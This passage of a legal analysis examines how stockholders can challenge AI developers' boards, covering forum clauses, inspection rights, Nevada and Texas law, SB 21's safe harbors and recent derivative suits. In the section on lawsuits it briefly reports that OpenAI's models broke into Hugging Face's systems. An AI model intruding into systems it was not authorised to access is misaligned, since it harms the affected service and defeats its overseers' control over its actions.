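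A company can also use a sale to obtain releases, because every stockholder is waiting to be paid. In April 2026, the Court of Chancery found that OnSolve had breached its charter by withholding merger payments until stockholders signed documents containing a release (*Conditioning Merger Payment on Release Constituted Breach of Certificate*, 2026).

### Can a company choose the court?

A company's charter can require stockholders to bring derivative and fiduciary claims in Delaware. Stockholders keep their claims but cannot try them before a local jury, because the Court of Chancery has no juries. In July 2025, the California Supreme Court held that the lack of a jury does not by itself make such a clause unenforceable. Goodwin's *California Supreme Court Delivers Major Win for Delaware Forum-Selection Clauses* (2025) explains that the case began when a minority stockholder of EpicentRx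 sued in California, where the Delaware company has its headquarters. Most stockholders of a San Francisco AI developer with this clause can therefore expect to litigate in Delaware.

A Delaware company's charter and bylaws cannot prohibit stockholders from bringing claims about its internal affairs in Delaware courts, or make a stockholder who brings such a claim pay the company's legal fees. Linklaters' *Delaware Enacts Additional 2025 Delaware Corporate Law and Alternative Entity Statute Amendments* reports that in 2025 the state extended the ban on fee-shifting to other claims that people bring as stockholders. Without this ban, the former employee would risk a legal bill far larger than the likely gain from winning.

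A signed contract can require a dispute involving fiduciary duties to be heard outside Delaware. Masimo, a medical device company, sued its founder in Delaware, alleging that an employment agreement resulted from breaches of fiduciary duty. According to Chancery Pulse (2026), the court sent the dispute to California because the agreement required it. A suit over an AI developer's contract with its chief executive might also have to leave Delaware if the contract had a similar clause.

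Companies can also use stockholder agreements to send some internal disputes to private arbitrators. Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* traces this power to Section 122(18), which Delaware added in August 2024, and discusses two Court of Chancery opinions on the subject from July and August 2026. The former employee would have a good argument against arbitration if only the large investors had signed the agreement. But a derivative claim belongs to the company, so the directors could argue that the company's own signature is enough to require arbitration. Arbitration hearings are usually private, so the public might never learn what the board knew about a dangerous model.

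### Does California's inspection statute help?

Many AI developers are Delaware companies run from California, and Section 1601 of California's corporations code gives inspection rights to stockholders of any company with its principal executive office in the state. Daniel Grove, a former JUUL employee who had exercised options for 5,000 shares, tried to use it in December 2019, and JUUL asked the Delaware court to stop him.

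Laster held that the waivers in Grove's option documents covered only Section 220, so they did not affect any rights Grove had under California law. But he held that Grove had no such rights, because inspection concerns JUUL's internal affairs, which Delaware law governs. JUUL's charter also required Grove to bring any inspection suit in Delaware. Laster did not decide whether Grove had validly waived his Section 220 rights, because Grove had not made a demand under that statute.

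A California court might disagree about which law applies. A California appeals court allowed inspection of a Delaware company under a related statute in 1983, and Laster acknowledged that many authorities support that approach before rejecting it. A stockholder of a company with no Delaware forum clause has the best chance of testing the question. Winning would bring only a modest benefit, because California's statute covers accounting records and board minutes, much as Delaware's does. Its main advantages are broader access to subsidiaries' records, a chance of recovering legal fees and, for someone like Grove, a way around a waiver that names only Section 220.

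### Moving to Nevada or Texas

A stockholder cannot avoid Delaware's rules by suing in California, but the company can by reincorporating in another state. Nevada's corporation statute and the Texas Business Organizations Code, which Texas amended through Senate Bill 29 in May 2025, differ from Delaware law on four relevant points.

| Question | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do directors owe damages? | For disloyalty or bad faith, and for gross negligence unless the charter exculpates them | Only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, unless the charter is stricter | Much the same as Nevada, but only at listed companies and those that opt in |
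| Who can inspect board minutes? | Any stockholder with a proper purpose | The statute gives stockholders no general right to them | Holders of 5 percent, or of any amount for six months, with a proper purpose |
| How much stock does a derivative plaintiff need? | Any amount, except in suits over a PBC's balancing requirement | Any amount | Up to 3 percent, if an eligible company adopts a threshold |
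| Must the plaintiff first ask the board to sue? | Not if asking would be futile | Not if asking would be futile | Yes, except at closely held companies |

**Nevada's** liability rule covers officers as well as directors and applies to every corporation, private or listed. Its courts require proof that the directors knew their conduct was wrong. In the strongest version of the running example, the directors knowingly let the company violate SB 53, so they could still owe damages. A claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors, who had no system for hearing about food safety, would be harder to win. A stockholder would have to prove that the directors knew it was wrong not to have a system, which is difficult if they never thought about it.

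Inspecting records is even harder. Nevada law allows only holders of at least 15 percent of the stock to inspect financial records, and they cannot use this right if the company sends its stockholders detailed annual financial statements. The strategic investor holds 14 percent, so it would have to join with Fund A to qualify. The two could then see the company's accounts, but not the minutes of the safety vote.

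**Texas** gives stockholders better access to minutes, though it excludes emails and text messages unless they carry out a corporate action. The larger obstacle is that a company can set a minimum ownership stake for derivative suits if its common stock is listed, or if it has at least 500 stockholders and has opted in to the state's new liability rule. Closely held companies, which have fewer than 35 stockholders and no listing, are exempt from most of the rules on derivative suits.

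If the developer in the running example were a Texas company with a 3 percent threshold, a derivative plaintiff would need 30 million shares, worth $15 billion. Funds A and B have 24 million between them. They could bring a balancing suit together in Delaware, but in Texas they would need another 6 million shares to bring even an ordinary oversight claim. The strategic investor, which wanted the promise deleted, would be the only one of the four stockholders able to sue alone.

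A Delaware company generally needs the approval of a majority of its voting stock to move its incorporation to another state. TripAdvisor stockholders challenged its plan to reincorporate in Nevada, arguing that the directors and the controlling stockholder would gain protection from lawsuits. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that protection from hypothetical future claims was too speculative a benefit to justify closer review (Manwaring, Carroll and Lagoumis, *Delaware Court of Chancery and Delaware Supreme Court Top 10 Cases*, 2026). The result might differ if the AI developer's board proposed a move just after receiving an inspection demand about the deleted promise.

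Moving the company to another state does not erase liability for what directors did beforehand, because Delaware's conversion statute preserves it. Access to records is less secure, so a stockholder who has already sued under Section 220 would be in a better position than one who waits until the company is no longer a Delaware corporation.

### What happened to xAI's stockholders?

Elon Musk's xAI has come under the law of both stricter states and was never a Delaware company. Until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, a stockholder who objected to a change in its safety policy faced Nevada's liability rule and the state's 15 percent requirement for financial records. Nevada courts, like Delaware's, generally end a derivative claim when the plaintiff loses their shares in a merger, so the sale probably ended any derivative complaint about xAI's earlier conduct.

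As SpaceX stockholders, xAI's former owners now depend on Texas law. While SpaceX was private, the new liability rule applied only if the company opted in. Since its listing, the rule has applied automatically, but the 3 percent threshold still requires a provision in the company's certificate or bylaws. Tesla, which Musk also runs, adopted the maximum threshold of 3 percent in May 2025, the same month Texas allowed it. At Tesla's market value then, a plaintiff needed more than $30 billion of stock to meet it. A SpaceX stockholder who wants to sue over xAI's safety policy would therefore need to check the certificate and bylaws for a threshold.

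## Does SB 21's protection for controlling stockholders cover a safety policy change?

SB 21's safe harbor for controlling stockholders usually does not cover a safety policy change. It protects deals that give a controller something the other stockholders do not get, and a controller ordinarily gets no such benefit when a board deletes a safety promise. The directors in the running example would rely on the business judgment rule instead, as they could have before 2025. Section 144 matters more if the deletion was part of the bargain for the strategic investor's contract. The board would then be well protected against conflict-of-interest claims if it knew about the bargain and approved it carefully, but it would lose that protection if it did not know.

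### How courts reviewed controllers' deals before 2025

A controlling stockholder can enrich itself by having the company trade with it on terms that are bad for the company. Courts normally defer to independent directors or to a stockholder vote, but a controller may influence both. Delaware courts therefore applied their strictest test, entire fairness, which required the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Directors could not meet this test merely by showing that they honestly believed the deal was fair. Judges can seldom decide fairness from a complaint alone, so these suits usually survived a motion to dismiss, and defendants faced discovery and perhaps a trial.

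The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) traces how the test developed. In a 1983 case about a parent company buying out its subsidiary's other stockholders, the court said there was "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware." Deal lawyers responded by imitating a bargain between strangers, either having a committee of independent directors negotiate with the controller or letting the minority stockholders vote on the deal. By 1994, either device shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but the court still examined fairness.

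In 2014, the court held that the business judgment rule would protect a controller's buyout if the deal used both a committee and a minority stockholder vote from the start. Ten years later, in *Match Group*, it applied the same two conditions to any deal in which a controller stood on both sides and received a benefit that the other stockholders did not share. After that decision, even a company buying a warehouse from its controller needed both the committee and the vote to get that protection.

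It was also hard to predict who counted as a controller. A holder of more than half the votes did, but a smaller holder could also count by running the business or dominating the board during a particular deal. Laster (2026), in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, notes that Delaware judges had found that a 35 percent holder controlled one company and that a 46 percent holder did not control another. In one case, Elon Musk counted as Tesla's controller with 22.1 percent, largely because of his roles at the company and his ties to its directors.

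Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents SB 21 as an effort to restore predictability after decisions like *Match Group*. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many saw the law as an attempt to win back companies considering leaving Delaware.

### What the amended statute requires

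Section 144 of the Delaware Code now defines a controlling stockholder as any person who, together with affiliates and associates, meets one of three tests:

- **Majority of votes.** The person owns or controls most of the votes in the general election of directors, or in the election of directors who together have most of the board's votes.
- **Right to choose the board.** The person has a right, "by contract or otherwise", to select and elect a majority of the board.
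- **One-third plus management power.** The person has at least one-third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, which together amount to the power of a majority holder.

A person who meets none of these tests is not a controller, whatever other influence they have. If two or more people meet the definition only by acting together under an agreement or understanding, they are a control group, and the same rules apply.

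SB 21 also reduced what a company must do to protect a deal with its controller:

| Deal with a controller | After *Match Group* | Under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deal, such as a supply contract | Committee approval and a minority vote, or proof of fairness | Committee approval, a minority vote, or proof of fairness |
| Going-private deal, which buys out the other stockholders | Committee approval and a minority vote, or proof of fairness | The same two approvals, or proof of fairness |

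The committee must have at least two directors, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. It must have the power to negotiate the deal and to reject it. Its members must know the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested members must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If the company uses a stockholder vote instead, the deal must be conditioned on approval by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders, who must be informed and free from coercion.

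A separate safe harbor covers deals with a director or officer, or with another business in which a director or officer has a role or a financial interest. The full board can usually approve these deals through a majority of its disinterested directors. At listed companies, the presumption of independence makes these directors harder to challenge. If the deal is with a controller, the presumption applies only if the board has also found the director independent of that controller under the exchange's criteria.

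When a safe harbor applies, a stockholder can get neither damages nor a court order against the people it protects. Being unable to get a court order may be worse for a stockholder who objects to a weaker safety policy, because the suit would aim to restore the company's earlier safety promise.

SB 21 also bars damages against controllers for carelessness. They can still owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law, or an improper personal benefit. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that controllers get this protection automatically, while directors get it only if the charter provides for it. The protection also applies outside conflicted deals, so it is the part of Section 144 most likely to cover a controller's role in an ordinary safety decision.

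### Who has to plead that the safe harbor fails?

Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, tested the new law six weeks after the governor signed it. Clearway had bought an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder. A committee reportedly approved the deal at $107 million, and it closed at $117 million without a vote of the minority stockholders. Under *Match Group*, the defendants would have had to litigate fairness because there was no such vote. SB 21 let them argue that the committee's approval was enough.

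Rutledge argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable relief and eliminated existing claims. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. The safe harbors therefore apply even to deals made before SB 21, except in lawsuits that were pending or complete by February 17, 2025. The court was answering constitutional questions, so it did not decide whether Clearway's committee met the statute's requirements.

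That June, the Court of Chancery held in *Ayers v. Foley* (Will, 2026) that a derivative plaintiff must plead specific facts suggesting that the safe harbor's requirements were not met. Patrick Ayers had sued over a $50 million stock grant made to the founder of Fidelity National Financial one day before the company moved from Delaware to Nevada. The company records he had obtained through an inspection demand hurt his case. The minutes showed that the founder had asked for $60 million, that a committee had bargained him down, and that another committee had taken legal and compensation advice before agreeing.

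Ayers had more success with his claim about the directors' own pay. The directors had approved it themselves without a qualifying stockholder vote, so they would have to prove that it was fair.

The burden is lighter in a direct suit, where the plaintiff needs only facts that support a reasonable inference that the safe harbor fails. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) found that a stockholder of the sweetener maker Whole Earth Brands had met this burden. The chief executive had leaked confidential financial information to his father's firm, which then offered to buy the company. The chief executive refused to promise in writing not to leak more. The board suspended him, learned of the leak, and then sent him confidential papers about the sale anyway. The company later told stockholders that he had received no information about the process.

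Will held that the board might have been grossly negligent and that the stockholders might have voted on false information, so neither approval secured the safe harbor at that stage. But only two of the seven directors remained in the case: the chief executive and a director who had negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement for himself. The charter exculpated the other five from liability for carelessness, and the complaint did not allege that they acted in bad faith. Directors who lose the safe harbor therefore still have their other defenses, which are often sufficient to defeat the claims against them.

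### Is a foundation or trust a controlling stockholder?

A body that elects most of a company's directors almost certainly meets the definition of "controlling stockholder", even if it owns little or no stock. The statute covers "any person", and its test for a right to choose the board includes contractual rights. The definition does not require share ownership, though a trust might argue otherwise based on the word "stockholder".

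Holding only roughly 22 percent of OpenAI's stock does not rule out the OpenAI Foundation as a controller under SB 21, because the test for a right to choose the board has no minimum holding. Laster wrote in a footnote to a recent opinion that no one can be a controller under the new law without at least one-third of the votes, but he cited only the test that combines votes with managerial authority. He was also deciding a case under the old law, so the remark does not bind later courts.

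The definition probably applies to the main holders as follows:

| Holder | Power over the board | Controller? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors, one with an additional approval | Very likely |
| Anthropic's founders, through their company | 50.1% of the vote for the other three directors | Probably |
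| Microsoft, at OpenAI | About 23% of the stock, but appoints no directors | No |
| Amazon and Google, at Anthropic | 28% of the stock between them, but no vote | No |
| Trust in the running example | Elects four of seven directors | Yes |
| Strategic investor in the running example | 14% of the stock and one director | No |

One of the four board seats that the Anthropic trust fills requires additional approval. If someone else can block that choice, the trust selects only three of seven directors at its own discretion, which is not a majority. But the trust owns all the stock that elects those four directors, so it should still meet the majority-of-votes test.

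The founders' company could be a second controller under the same test. The general election it dominates fills only three seats, so a court might read the statute to mean an election for control of the whole board. The text better supports the simpler reading, under which a company can have two controllers who disagree.

If Thinking Machines Lab is a Delaware company, the answer could depend on who has the right to fill Mira Murati's board seat. Delaware lets a charter give one director more votes than the others. If Murati's vote still outweighs those of all the other directors combined, whoever has the right to fill her seat is a controller.

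Controllers can owe fiduciary duties to the company and its other stockholders. According to Mayer Brown, a 2024 ruling applied such duties to a controller that used its votes to change the status quo. The ruling could matter to a trust that replaces directors to restore a safety promise. If the company lost a large contract as a result, investors might accuse the trustees of carelessness. SB 21 would protect the trust from damages on that claim. The law was written largely to reassure companies with powerful owners, but it could also reduce the legal risk for a trust that intervenes on safety.

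### Could the strategic investor be a controller?

The strategic investor in the running example falls well outside the definition. Even if it formed a group with Funds A and B, the three would have only 16.4 percent of the votes, less than half of what the one-third test requires.

Before SB 21, courts deciding whether a stockholder controlled a company could consider its leverage as a customer, supplier or lender. In a 2006 case that Laster discusses, a judge allowed a claim that two stockholders with 17.1 percent of the votes controlled a company. They could also block certain decisions, and they were its only significant customers. A court might have treated an investor similarly if an AI developer depended on it for computing power. SB 21 makes that dependence irrelevant to control unless the investor also has one-third of the votes or a right to choose most of the board.

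The stockholder in the running example would probably have lost this argument anyway. An investor in Footprint, a private packaging company, held 26.4 percent of the votes, and the investor's chief executive chaired Footprint's board. Together they had lent the company $61 million. Laster still found that the complaint did not show control, mainly because other large holders could offset the investor's votes and the investor could designate only one of ten directors. The investor in the running example has a smaller stake, and a trust elects most of the developer's board.

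A stockholder who is not a controller owes the company no fiduciary duties and can vote for its own benefit. But Section 144 preserves claims that a stockholder knowingly helped directors breach their duties. If the strategic investor is liable for the deletion, it will probably be on such a claim.

### Does the controller benefit from the deletion?

Section 144 covers an "act or transaction", and a board's vote to delete a promise is an act in the ordinary sense. The harder requirement to meet is that the controller be a party to the act or receive "a financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally".

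The trust in the running example has no economic stake, so it gains nothing financially. A stockholder could argue that the trust receives an "other benefit" if the deletion advances its purpose. That argument is weak at a PBC because the company has also committed itself to a public benefit. The argument would be stronger if the trust's purpose differed from the company's, or if a trustee had a private arrangement with the strategic investor.

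If a weaker safety policy raised the value of OpenAI's shares, the OpenAI Foundation would gain in proportion with every other stockholder, so the benefit would be shared. The Foundation also holds rights to further OpenAI stock. If those rights gained value in a way that ordinary shares did not, a stockholder could point to an unshared benefit. The stockholder would still need to connect that benefit to the particular decision, since almost anything a company does may affect the company's value.

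If a safety policy change gives the controlling stockholder no benefit that other stockholders don't share, SB 21's safe harbor for controllers does not apply. The directors hardly need it, because entire fairness review didn't apply to such decisions even before SB 21. The court would presume that their vote was a valid business judgment, subject to the public benefit corporation rules and their separate safe harbor in Section 365(b).

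The "other benefit" wording may cause more trouble for a trust that strengthens a safety policy. If the trust pressed the board to add a promise to pause, and that promise led the company to give up a profitable release, investors might say the trust had advanced its own purpose at their expense. A cautious board could send the decision to a committee of two disinterested directors. The committee could include directors the trust had elected, because being elected by an interested party is not in itself evidence of a conflict.

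### What if the deletion clears the way for the contract?

The strategic investor in the running example is not a controlling stockholder, but its designee sits on the board. If the designee is an officer of the investor or owns the investor's stock, the contract falls under the rules for directors' conflicts.

Whether the deletion also falls under them depends on whether it was part of the same deal. In *Ayers*, the plaintiff wanted the founder's stock grant and the other directors' raises treated as one transaction. Will refused because the plaintiff had dropped his allegation that one was traded for the other, and because the two decisions had followed different processes. She contrasted an earlier case in which a whole board had approved everyone's awards together. The two weeks between the deletion and the investor's contract would not be enough to show a single deal, but a draft contract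 that made payment conditional on the deletion might be.

Suppose the stockholder finds that draft, and the board knew about the condition when it approved the deal. Six of the seven directors have no interest in the contract, so four of them must vote for it. The trust's four directors could approve it alone. If they knew the material facts, acted in good faith and were not grossly negligent, the safe harbor would protect the directors from claims based on the designee's conflict. A board can therefore openly trade a safety promise for revenue without losing this protection. Under Section 144, that trade is like any other contract term, and the directors decide what the promise is worth.

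The company could also ask its stockholders to approve the deal. Holders other than the investor own 860 million shares. If half of those shares voted, just over 215 million votes in favor would be enough, or about a quarter of the disinterested stock. A board would have little reason to hold this vote if its disinterested directors had already approved the deal.

Now suppose the designee told only the chief executive about the condition, and the trust's directors approved the deletion as a safety matter and the contract as a commercial one. They would not have known a material fact about the deal, so their approval should not secure the safe harbor. The directors could still try to prove the contract was fair to the company and its stockholders. The public isn't part of that test, so a generous price could help them even if the deletion made the model more dangerous to outsiders.

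If the safe harbor failed, the trust's directors would probably still escape liability, like most of the board in *Dodiya*. The designee would face a much greater risk, because hiding the condition to help an employer looks like disloyalty, which exculpation does not cover. The stockholder could then accuse the investor of knowingly assisting the designee. In *Drakes Landing*, a similar claim against MPower's lenders failed because the PBC safe harbor protected the directors who approved the financing. The designee in the running example cannot use that protection because of a conflict of interest.

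If the investor instead held 40 percent of the votes and managed the developer's business, it would probably be a controller. A deal that combined the contract with the deletion would then need approval by an empowered committee or the minority stockholders, or proof of fairness. But a deal that met one of those conditions would get broader protection than the director's deal. The safe harbor for directors' conflicts bars relief based on the conflict itself, while the one for controllers' deals bars relief on any "claim based on a breach of fiduciary duty". Read literally, that language could also block a claim that the board had failed to balance profit against safety, as long as the committee had acted properly.

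Under Section 144, a stockholder can still seek a court order on the ground that the company did not approve a decision in compliance with its charter. This matters especially at OpenAI, whose charter has a mission-only clause. If OpenAI's directors dropped a safety promise to win a contract, the safe harbor should not prevent a court from enforcing that clause. The statute also preserves suits over violations of certain government agreements and orders, which may include OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. This protection does not extend to a promise that appears only in a safety framework.

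### Why an oversight claim is different

A safe harbor protects something that directors or stockholders approved, but an oversight claim usually concerns a failure to act. A committee that never received a warning can't have approved how the company handled it. An oversight claim also doesn't require that anyone profited from the failure.

The two kinds of claim also require different degrees of fault. A plaintiff can defeat a committee's or board's approval under Section 144 by showing gross negligence, but an oversight claim against directors requires bad faith. If the trust's directors recklessly approved the strategic investor's contract without reading it, they could lose the safe harbor without being liable for an oversight failure. Their approval could not protect them if they knowingly let the company violate SB 53 to satisfy the investor.

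The bar on damages for carelessness does not protect controllers in that situation either. A trust that knew about the violation and kept its directors in office to continue it would risk a finding of bad faith, but one that failed to notice the violation would not owe damages. SB 21 therefore gives trustees little financial reason to watch the board more closely, although they may have better reasons to do so.

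### The dispute over SB 21

The best argument for SB 21 is that the old rules were expensive and unpredictable. Plaintiffs could often survive a motion to dismiss just by pleading that a controller stood on both sides of a transaction, and defendants might settle a weak case to avoid a trial. The opposite rulings on the 35 percent and 46 percent holders show why companies wanted a clearer test. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the law in *Rutledge*. Law professors filed briefs on both sides. *Brief of Corporate Law Professors as Amici Curiae*, which DiTomo, Carnahan and Perrone (2025) filed for one group of professors, urged the court to uphold the law.

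This argument has little to do with most safety decisions, because the business judgment rule already protected a board that weakened a safety policy without enriching the company's controller. Predictability matters more for developers that sign large contracts with their investors. Under SB 21, an investor with a 14 percent stake does not become a controller just because the developer depends on it for computing power.

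Critics can answer that the investor has real power whether or not the statute calls it a controlling stockholder. Laster calculates that if 80 percent of shares vote, a 26.4 percent holder needs only 27 percent of the other votes cast to win. Many statutes presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent, including Delaware's business combination law, which uses 20 percent. A fixed floor of one-third ignores much of this influence. But on the same assumptions, a 14 percent holder would need about 41 percent of the other votes. At a developer where a trust elects most directors, winning that vote would still not give the holder control of the board. The investor's influence comes mainly from its contract, so lowering the floor to 20 percent would not help the stockholder in the running example.

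Open Casebook also criticizes the minority vote, because a majority of votes cast can represent less than half of the stockholders whom the vote is supposed to protect. This weakness is serious in a buyout but matters less for safety policies, which boards seldom put to a stockholder vote. The reduction from two approvals to one matters more. After *Match Group*, a controller that wanted a safety promise removed for its own commercial benefit needed approval from both a committee and the other stockholders to avoid a fairness review, but under SB 21 a committee of two directors can be enough.

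Of SB 21's changes, the limit on the Court of Chancery's equitable powers has the most direct effect on safety. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) recounts that academics had questioned whether this limit went too far, but the critics' constitutional objection failed in *Rutledge*. Equitable powers let a court stop or undo a transaction, while damages only compensate the company afterward. A stockholder worried about a dangerous model would much rather have the pause promise restored before training resumes. If a controller's deal required removing the promise and met the safe harbor, a judge could not order the directors or the controller to restore it merely because they had breached their fiduciary duties.

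## What have lawsuits against AI company directors shown so far?

Stockholders have sued AI companies' directors over lost money, alleged lawbreaking and conflicts of interest, but none of the known suits challenges a weaker safety policy or concerns catastrophic risk. Most of the suits are against listed companies. In the five main cases, no court has yet decided whether the directors breached their duties.

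| Company | Who sued | For whom | Main complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq (private) | Two former engineers, October 2026 | Probably themselves | The board handed technology and staff to Nvidia without a stockholder vote | Unproven; Groq denies the claims |
| Microsoft | A stockholder, June 2026 | The company | Directors knowingly allowed copyright infringement | Unproven |
| Alphabet | A stockholder, November 2026 | The company | Directors ignored warnings about unlawful AI training | Unproven |
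| Nvidia | A stockholder, November 2026 | The company | Misleading statements about a firm suspected of diverting chips to China | Unproven |
| Tesla | Two pension funds and three individuals, May and June 2024 | The company | Elon Musk's share sales and his founding of xAI | Delaware court dismissed the suits in April 2026; plaintiffs appealed in May |

### Groq and other private companies

Groq designs chips for running AI models and has no connection to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology on a nonexclusive basis in a deal worth about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and an estimated 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia, while Groq remained a separate company. Lawyers call this a reverse acqui-hire, because the buyer gets the people and technology without buying the company.

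Two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued in Delaware on October 2, 2026, over Groq's $20 billion deal with Nvidia, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (Kwon, 2026). They say the deal cost ordinary stockholders billions of dollars. They allege that about $17 billion went to Groq as license fees, which created a tax bill, and about $3 billion in Nvidia stock went to certain executives and employees. Groq says the suit has no merit and that the deal gave investors and employees substantial value. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* adds that the complaint accuses the directors and a former officer of not seeking the best price.

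Law360 calls the plaintiffs former stockholders, so they are probably suing directly for their own losses. The lack of a stockholder vote helps them do that, because Delaware requires one before a company sells substantially all its assets, and a company that wrongly withholds the vote injures its stockholders personally. Groq can answer that no vote was required because it licensed its technology and still owns it. If the plaintiffs complained only that Nvidia paid too little, the claim would probably belong to Groq, as in *Brookfield*.

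Rubin and Serebrin resemble the former employee in the running example, but they claim a share of billions, while the former employee could hope for about $10,000.

Suits over the sale of a private company can get past a motion to dismiss. *Judge Allows Shareholder Claims That Directors Breached Duty To Continue* (Mealey's, 2025) describes a suit by common stockholders of a robotaxi developer that merged with Amazon. The Delaware judge let part of the case proceed after finding that the stockholders had adequately alleged breaches of duty by more than half of the directors.

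No stockholder suit over a safety policy at OpenAI or xAI appears to be on the public record, and none of the suits described here involves Anthropic. One of these companies may still have received an inspection demand that was never made public. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it was Delaware's justice department that served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

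xAI's merger with SpaceX might have seemed likely to attract a suit, because Musk ran both companies. But Nevada's liability rule makes such suits hard to win. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), from a blog on directors' and officers' liability, explains that Nevada law also presumes that nobody breached a duty if a committee of disinterested directors approved the deal. A lack of suits at xAI therefore wouldn't show that its stockholders were content.

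### Why *Musk v. OpenAI* was different

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it when it was a nonprofit, brought the best-known lawsuit over its mission. He did not sue as a stockholder, since a nonprofit has no stock. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so he did not have to satisfy the rules on stock ownership or demand futility.

In May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, according to *How Mission-Driven Corporations Are Reshaping Corporate Governance* (Escobar, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and its verdict on timing does not settle what the directors of a public benefit corporation owe its stockholders. Escobar nevertheless sees the case as a sign that public benefit status is becoming more important.

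### Training data at Microsoft and Alphabet

On June 30, 2026, a Microsoft stockholder filed a derivative suit against 14 directors and officers in federal court in Washington State. Authors and publishers had been suing Microsoft since September 2023 for allegedly training AI models on their work without permission. According to The D&O Diary, the stockholder alleges that the directors knowingly let this happen and concealed both the practice and problems with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. An Adobe stockholder had filed a similar suit in April.

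The Microsoft complaint also relies on a federal law against false statements in proxy materials, the documents a listed company sends to stockholders before a vote. This claim lets the stockholder sue in federal court. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so a ruling on its directors' duties would not bind Delaware's courts.

The Alphabet suit followed on November 11 in a California federal court. It accuses 13 directors and officers of a strategy to train AI on pirated datasets and collect voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026), a post on a little-known blog. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the stockholder blames the board for a "tidal wave of litigation".

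Both suits use the kind of claim that Delaware courts take most seriously, that directors knowingly let a company break the law. But the Microsoft complaint also alleges that the board received regular reports and approved the main decisions. This allegation helps show what the directors knew, and it also suggests that the company had a working reporting system. Such a system protected Boeing's directors in their second case. The directors can also argue that they believed the training was lawful. This defense would be weaker for Alphabet's directors if the stockholder proved that they knew about pirated copies.

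The companies' losses are also uncertain. Newell, who writes about directors' liability for the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, said in August 2026 that these suits feel "a bit like placeholders". Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in one copyright case, but most of the others were still pending. Newell doubts that legal fees alone would support a claim against directors.

### Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed

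Nvidia supplies chips to most of the large AI developers, and its stockholders have used several of the available legal tools in 2026. In January, two of them sued for records about the company's agreements to pay the US government a percentage of certain chip sales to China (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Others brought a derivative suit over copyrighted training data.

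On November 18, the stockholder Steve Schnipper filed a derivative suit against Nvidia's current and former directors. The suit also names Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, and his interim successor. Schnipper alleges that Nvidia's filings were misleading about its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that reportedly bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed helped China evade export restrictions.

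Schnipper also alleges that Huang had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed has disputed the reports, and China has called the claims unsubstantiated. The US attorney general said on November 12 that the Justice Department had reached no conclusions about the executive. Another suit filed that month accuses Nvidia's directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*.

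In the commentary *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang*, Tian (2026) and co-author Jeffrey Sonnenfeld ask who conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed and whether the reviewers reported to independent directors. These are good questions for an inspection demand. But Tian and Sonnenfeld go too far when they argue that directors must personally monitor risks that threaten the company, even risks nobody could have foreseen. An oversight claim requires bad faith, so a director who honestly relied on the review would have a strong defense.

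### Tesla and the founding of xAI

Tesla stockholders sued over xAI, an AI developer they did not own, arguing that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had harmed Tesla by starting it in 2023. Rhode Island's state pension fund accused him of taking a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individuals said he had also moved employees, chips and data from Tesla to xAI. In both suits, the plaintiffs accused Tesla's directors of failing to oversee him. A third suit, brought by the investor Michael Perry, concerned Musk's share sales.

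None of the plaintiffs objected that xAI was dangerous. The pension fund argued instead that Tesla should have had the business.

The suits ended in Delaware without a ruling on these claims. In April 2024, Tesla had proposed moving its incorporation to Texas and requiring stockholders to bring derivative suits there. The plaintiffs filed between May 24 and June 13, and holders of 63 percent of the shares approved the change a few hours after the last filing. The Delaware Court of Chancery enforced the new rule in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) and declined to weigh the advantages of Texas law against Delaware's. Perry lost too, although his agreement with Tesla required him to sue in Delaware if he used its confidential records.

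The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13 (Price, 2026, *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move*). If they lose and have to start again in Texas, Tesla's 3 percent ownership threshold could be another obstacle.

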